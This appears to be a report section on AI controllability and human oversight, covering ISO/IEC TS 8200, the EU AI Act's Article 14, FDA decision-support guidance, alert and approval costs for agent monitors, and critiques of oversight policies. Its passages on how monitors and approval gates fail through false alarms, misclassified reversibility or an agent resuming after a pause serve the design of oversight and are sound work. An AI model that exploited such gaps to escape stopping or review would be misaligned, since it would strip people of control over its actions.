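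An AI system is controllable in this sense if it gives the controller enough information about its state to control it, and if it accepts and carries out the controller's instructions to change that state.

A state is a stage of the system's operation. For the agent that frees up storage space, the states might be listing files, waiting, deleting and stopped. ISO/IEC recommend that every state be meaningful for the system's task, observable by qualified people (through logs, for example), and reached through defined operations. They also recommend that each state last long enough for someone to test it or act on it. An agent that moves from listing files to deleting them within a millisecond would not follow that advice.

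Developers can't always list every state in advance, because the possible outputs of a deep-learning model are too varied. The specification treats uncertain states as unsafe. It also defines an "out of control" state, in which the system can't receive or execute feasible instructions, perhaps because a connection has failed or the computer has run out of resources.

TS 8200 distinguishes safety from correct operation. In one of its examples, AI software wrongly predicts that a loan applicant won't repay and blocks the loan. The system has failed, but it isn't necessarily in an unsafe state. An analyst using the kind of controllability analysis in ISO 26262 would start from a specified harm, such as the applicant losing their home without the loan, and ask whether the applicant or the bank could correct the refusal in time to prevent it.

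A control point is a part of the system's interface that a controller can use to control the system, such as a switch or a software function. The control points needed for one purpose form a span of control. To stop the storage agent safely, an employee might need both a pause command and the ability to withdraw the agent's permission to delete files. A pause command alone would be an insufficient span if the agent could resume by itself.

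In a transfer of control, one controller releases a set of control points and another takes them over, possibly with a confirmation. The transfer doesn't apply any control by itself, just as a driver can take hold of the steering wheel without turning it.

Controlling a system and transferring control both take time, energy and materials, and affect the surroundings, sometimes irreversibly. Pausing the storage agent might take two seconds, but an employee who takes over its work might need ten minutes to read the log. There can be uncertainty on both sides during the transfer. The agent may be partway through a command, and the employee may not know which files are gone or whether a colleague is already dealing with it. Designers should remove or reduce this uncertainty, and should ideally keep the transfer within reasonable limits of time and complexity. Under the specification, each project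 decides what is reasonable.

TS 8200 has separate parts on verification, which generally means checking a system against its requirements, and validation, which means checking that it suits its purpose. It covers functional and non-functional tests, and its annexes contain example documents for recording the results. A functional test of the storage agent could send a stop instruction in each state and check that the agent stops. A non-functional test could measure how long the agent takes to stop when the computer is overloaded. TS 8200 also covers retrospective validation, which could use records of real interventions after the agent has gone into service.

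These tests can show that a stop control works, but not that anyone would use it soon enough. ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, which is a weaker claim than the one behind an ISO 26262 rating. The storage agent could pass every test and still be rated C3 for deleting its backups, because the employee needs a minute to respond and the first files are gone in less than a second. Conversely, a nurse who has no control over the software can still prevent a tenfold overdose by not giving the injection.

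The standards also differ on whether software can be the controller. A monitoring program that halts the agent within milliseconds satisfies TS 8200 just as a person would, but under ISO 26262 a program inside the system can't improve the controllability rating.

### The EU's rules on oversight and reversal

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these measures for "high-risk" AI. This category includes uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and decisions on public benefits, and certain safety components of products regulated by other EU laws.

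Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* covers most of the steps in the table. The people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias
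- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. They must address reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The article doesn't specify how much time the overseer must have or what share of errors they must catch.

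Its treatment of automation bias also seems weak given the experimental evidence. The early-stage radiology residents often followed the AI's wrong risk estimates even though they were less confident in them, so awareness alone may not change what people do.

For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

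Reversibility also matters in Article 7, which governs changes to the list of high-risk uses. When the Commission considers a change, one criterion is whether people can easily correct or reverse the outcome. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights don't count as easily reversible. A company therefore can't argue under this criterion that a discriminatory rejection is easy to reverse because the applicant can appeal. The criterion affects which uses the law treats as high-risk, but doesn't require anyone to build an undo function.

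None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Type of high-risk AI | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

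Some systems will be exempt from the requirements for longer. If a company sells the first copy of a recruitment tool before the requirements start to apply, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

Article 14 also won't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to vehicle legislation. Under the 2026 regulation, it won't apply directly to machinery either. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

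### How the FDA treats urgent medical decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats lack of time as a reason to regulate software more strictly. Under a 2016 law, software that advises health professionals is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The criterion closest to controllability requires that professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

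The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision doesn't meet this criterion, because the professional probably won't have enough time for the review. The FDA issued this nonbinding guidance on 29 January, replacing a version issued three weeks earlier.

The FDA gives pairs of examples instead of a general time limit. In one pair, it doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements for software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event from information such as blood pressure and smoking history. If the same software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device. Another pair contrasts advice on chronic back pain with advice on back pain after an injury, which may need immediate treatment.

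Regulating software as a device still allows its use but subjects it to closer scrutiny when people have less chance to correct an error, as a worse controllability class does. The FDA's reasoning has also moved closer to controllability. According to National Law Review, the agency removed most of the language under which urgent software automatically failed a different criterion, about supporting a professional's judgement, and added time pressure to its discussion of independent review.

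The exemption never covers software that advises patients or caregivers, even if they have plenty of time. For software that advises professionals, the FDA recommends that developers identify its inputs, explain in plain language how they developed and tested it, and point out missing or unexpected data. They should put the information most relevant to the decision first, because too much detail can also prevent a proper review.

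*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, criticises the FDA for basing its concern about automation bias on a single 2004 paper. The FDA does cite only that paper when it argues that urgency makes the bias worse. In newer experiments, trained physicians often followed wrong advice even with more than 12 minutes per case. This supports the general concern but also suggests a gap in the FDA's approach, because a doctor with enough time to review a recommendation may still miss the error.

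### What alerts, approvals and delays cost

Alerts are meant to direct reviewers' attention, but they also use it up. Suppose one in 200 of an agent's actions is harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it flags about 48 harmful ones and 498 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten alerts are false. If reviewers get used to false alerts and check only half of all alerts properly, they stop about 24 of the 50 harmful actions.

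A less sensitive monitor might flag 80% of harmful actions and 0.5% of harmless ones, producing about 90 alerts. If reviewers check 90% of these properly, they stop 36 harmful actions. The more sensitive monitor would then prevent less harm, even though it flags more harmful actions. These figures are invented, so a company would have to measure how its own reviewers respond to false alarms.

Approval requests have the same weakness. If an agent asks permission for every action, the reviewer sees 199 harmless requests for each harmful one. People who oversee automated decisions are also often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, according to Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher quoted by Hindi (2025) in *Green*.

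A company could instead require approval only for actions that nobody can reverse. Anthropic estimates that these make up less than 1% of agents' actions, so a person could read each request with some care. This approach fails if the software wrongly classifies an action as reversible, because the action then goes ahead without any check.

A delay holds up correct decisions as well as wrong ones. If one email in 2,000 goes to the wrong customer, the 20-minute hold causes a total of 667 hours of delay for each mistake. That may be acceptable for contracts, but not for answers to a hospital's urgent questions.

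Stopping a system can be dangerous if it leaves work half finished. Suppose an agent is paying a supplier by subtracting money from one account and then adding it to another. If someone stops the agent between these steps, the money is missing from both accounts. A robot that stops while holding a heavy part may leave it hanging over someone.

TS 8200 defines an atomic operation as one guaranteed to happen either completely or not at all. If the payment is atomic, the stop control either lets it finish or cancels both steps.

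This makes the stop slower, but designers can limit the delay by making each operation small. The storage agent deletes 60,000 files in five minutes, or 200 a second. If it treats the whole job as one operation and can't cancel it, a stop instruction may take five minutes to take effect, by which time every file is gone. If it works in batches of 500, the stop takes at most 2.5 seconds. ISO/IEC also warn that not every change a system makes to its surroundings is reversible, so even a perfectly timed stop may not restore the original state.

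### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green objects that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green examines 41 policies and finds that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The evidence suggests that people usually can't. Explanations don't reliably solve this, because people may trust an algorithm more when its output is explained, whether or not the output is right.

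If oversight doesn't work, a policy that requires it gives a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm because a person will supposedly correct it. When harm occurs, the blame can shift from the people who chose and built the system to the employee who used it.

Green gives the example of an arrest in Detroit involving face recognition. If the public debate is only about whether officers checked a false match carefully enough, nobody has to justify the police department's decision to use the software.

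The same could happen at the benefits office. A clerk who had one minute to approve each refusal and couldn't see the claimant's payslips could not have caught the wrong income figure, yet the clerk's name would be on the decision.

Imperfect oversight still prevents some harm. In the dosing case, 63% of nurses would stop the 2.2-fold overdose, so removing their check from a hospital that already uses the tool would injure more patients. But Green's objection also concerns the decision to adopt the tool. Suppose it would cause ten such errors a month, while two overdoses a month reach patients without it. Nurses who catch 63% of the tool's errors would still let an average of 3.7 a month through, so patients would be safer if the hospital did not adopt it.

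Defenders of the EU's approach can also point out that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so a signature from someone who can't assess the case shouldn't be enough. Whether it is enough in practice depends on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between simple checklists, which may not show whether oversight works, and experiments, which cost more and apply only to a particular context. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have completed a course on automation bias, but only an experiment can show how many errors the staff catch.

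The strongest reply is to require that proof before deployment, as Green also proposes. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. If they can't, they shouldn't use the algorithm.

The agency could plant errors, like the wrong dose in the 29-nurse test, in realistic cases and give reviewers their normal workload, information and authority. It would need to repeat the test for other important errors, and again after a major change to the model or the workload. This testing is expensive, but without it the agency has no good basis for relying on its reviewers.

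Comparing the time available with the time needed can also help assign blame more fairly. If the clerk needed ten minutes and a payslip but had one minute and no payslip, the responsibility lies mainly with whoever designed the job. If the clerk had both and didn't use them, the agency has a better case for blaming the clerk. The comparison doesn't settle who is legally liable, but it prevents the agency from treating a person's presence as proof that they could have acted.

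### Treating the decision as uncontrollable

If nobody can show that people would intervene in time, the cautious choice is to treat the decision as C3. The organisation then has to either make the system safe enough without relying on a person to intervene, or not automate the decision.

Suppose a group of hospitals gives 2,000 weight-based doses a day, or 730,000 a year, and wants the tool to cause no more than one serious overdose a year. If nurses reliably caught 63% of the tool's serious overdose errors, it could make one such error in every 270,000 doses. If the hospitals don't count on nurses to catch errors, the limit is one in 730,000. To show with 95% confidence that the tool meets this stricter limit from random tests alone, the developers would need about 2.2 million representative cases without a serious error.

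That would be very hard for a language model that reads free text and calculates the dose in one step. A better design would leave the calculation to conventional software, require a unit with every weight, and block doses above a fixed limit for that patient. The nurse would still check the dose, but the safety argument wouldn't depend on that check.

For some decisions, partial automation is enough. The benefits office could let its software approve straightforward claims and leave every possible refusal to staff. A wrong approval would cost the office money, but it wouldn't leave a claimant unable to pay the rent. Staff would have to decide these claims from the original documents, without seeing the software's reasons. The office could also mix in some claims that the software would have approved, so that staff didn't assume they should refuse every claim they received.
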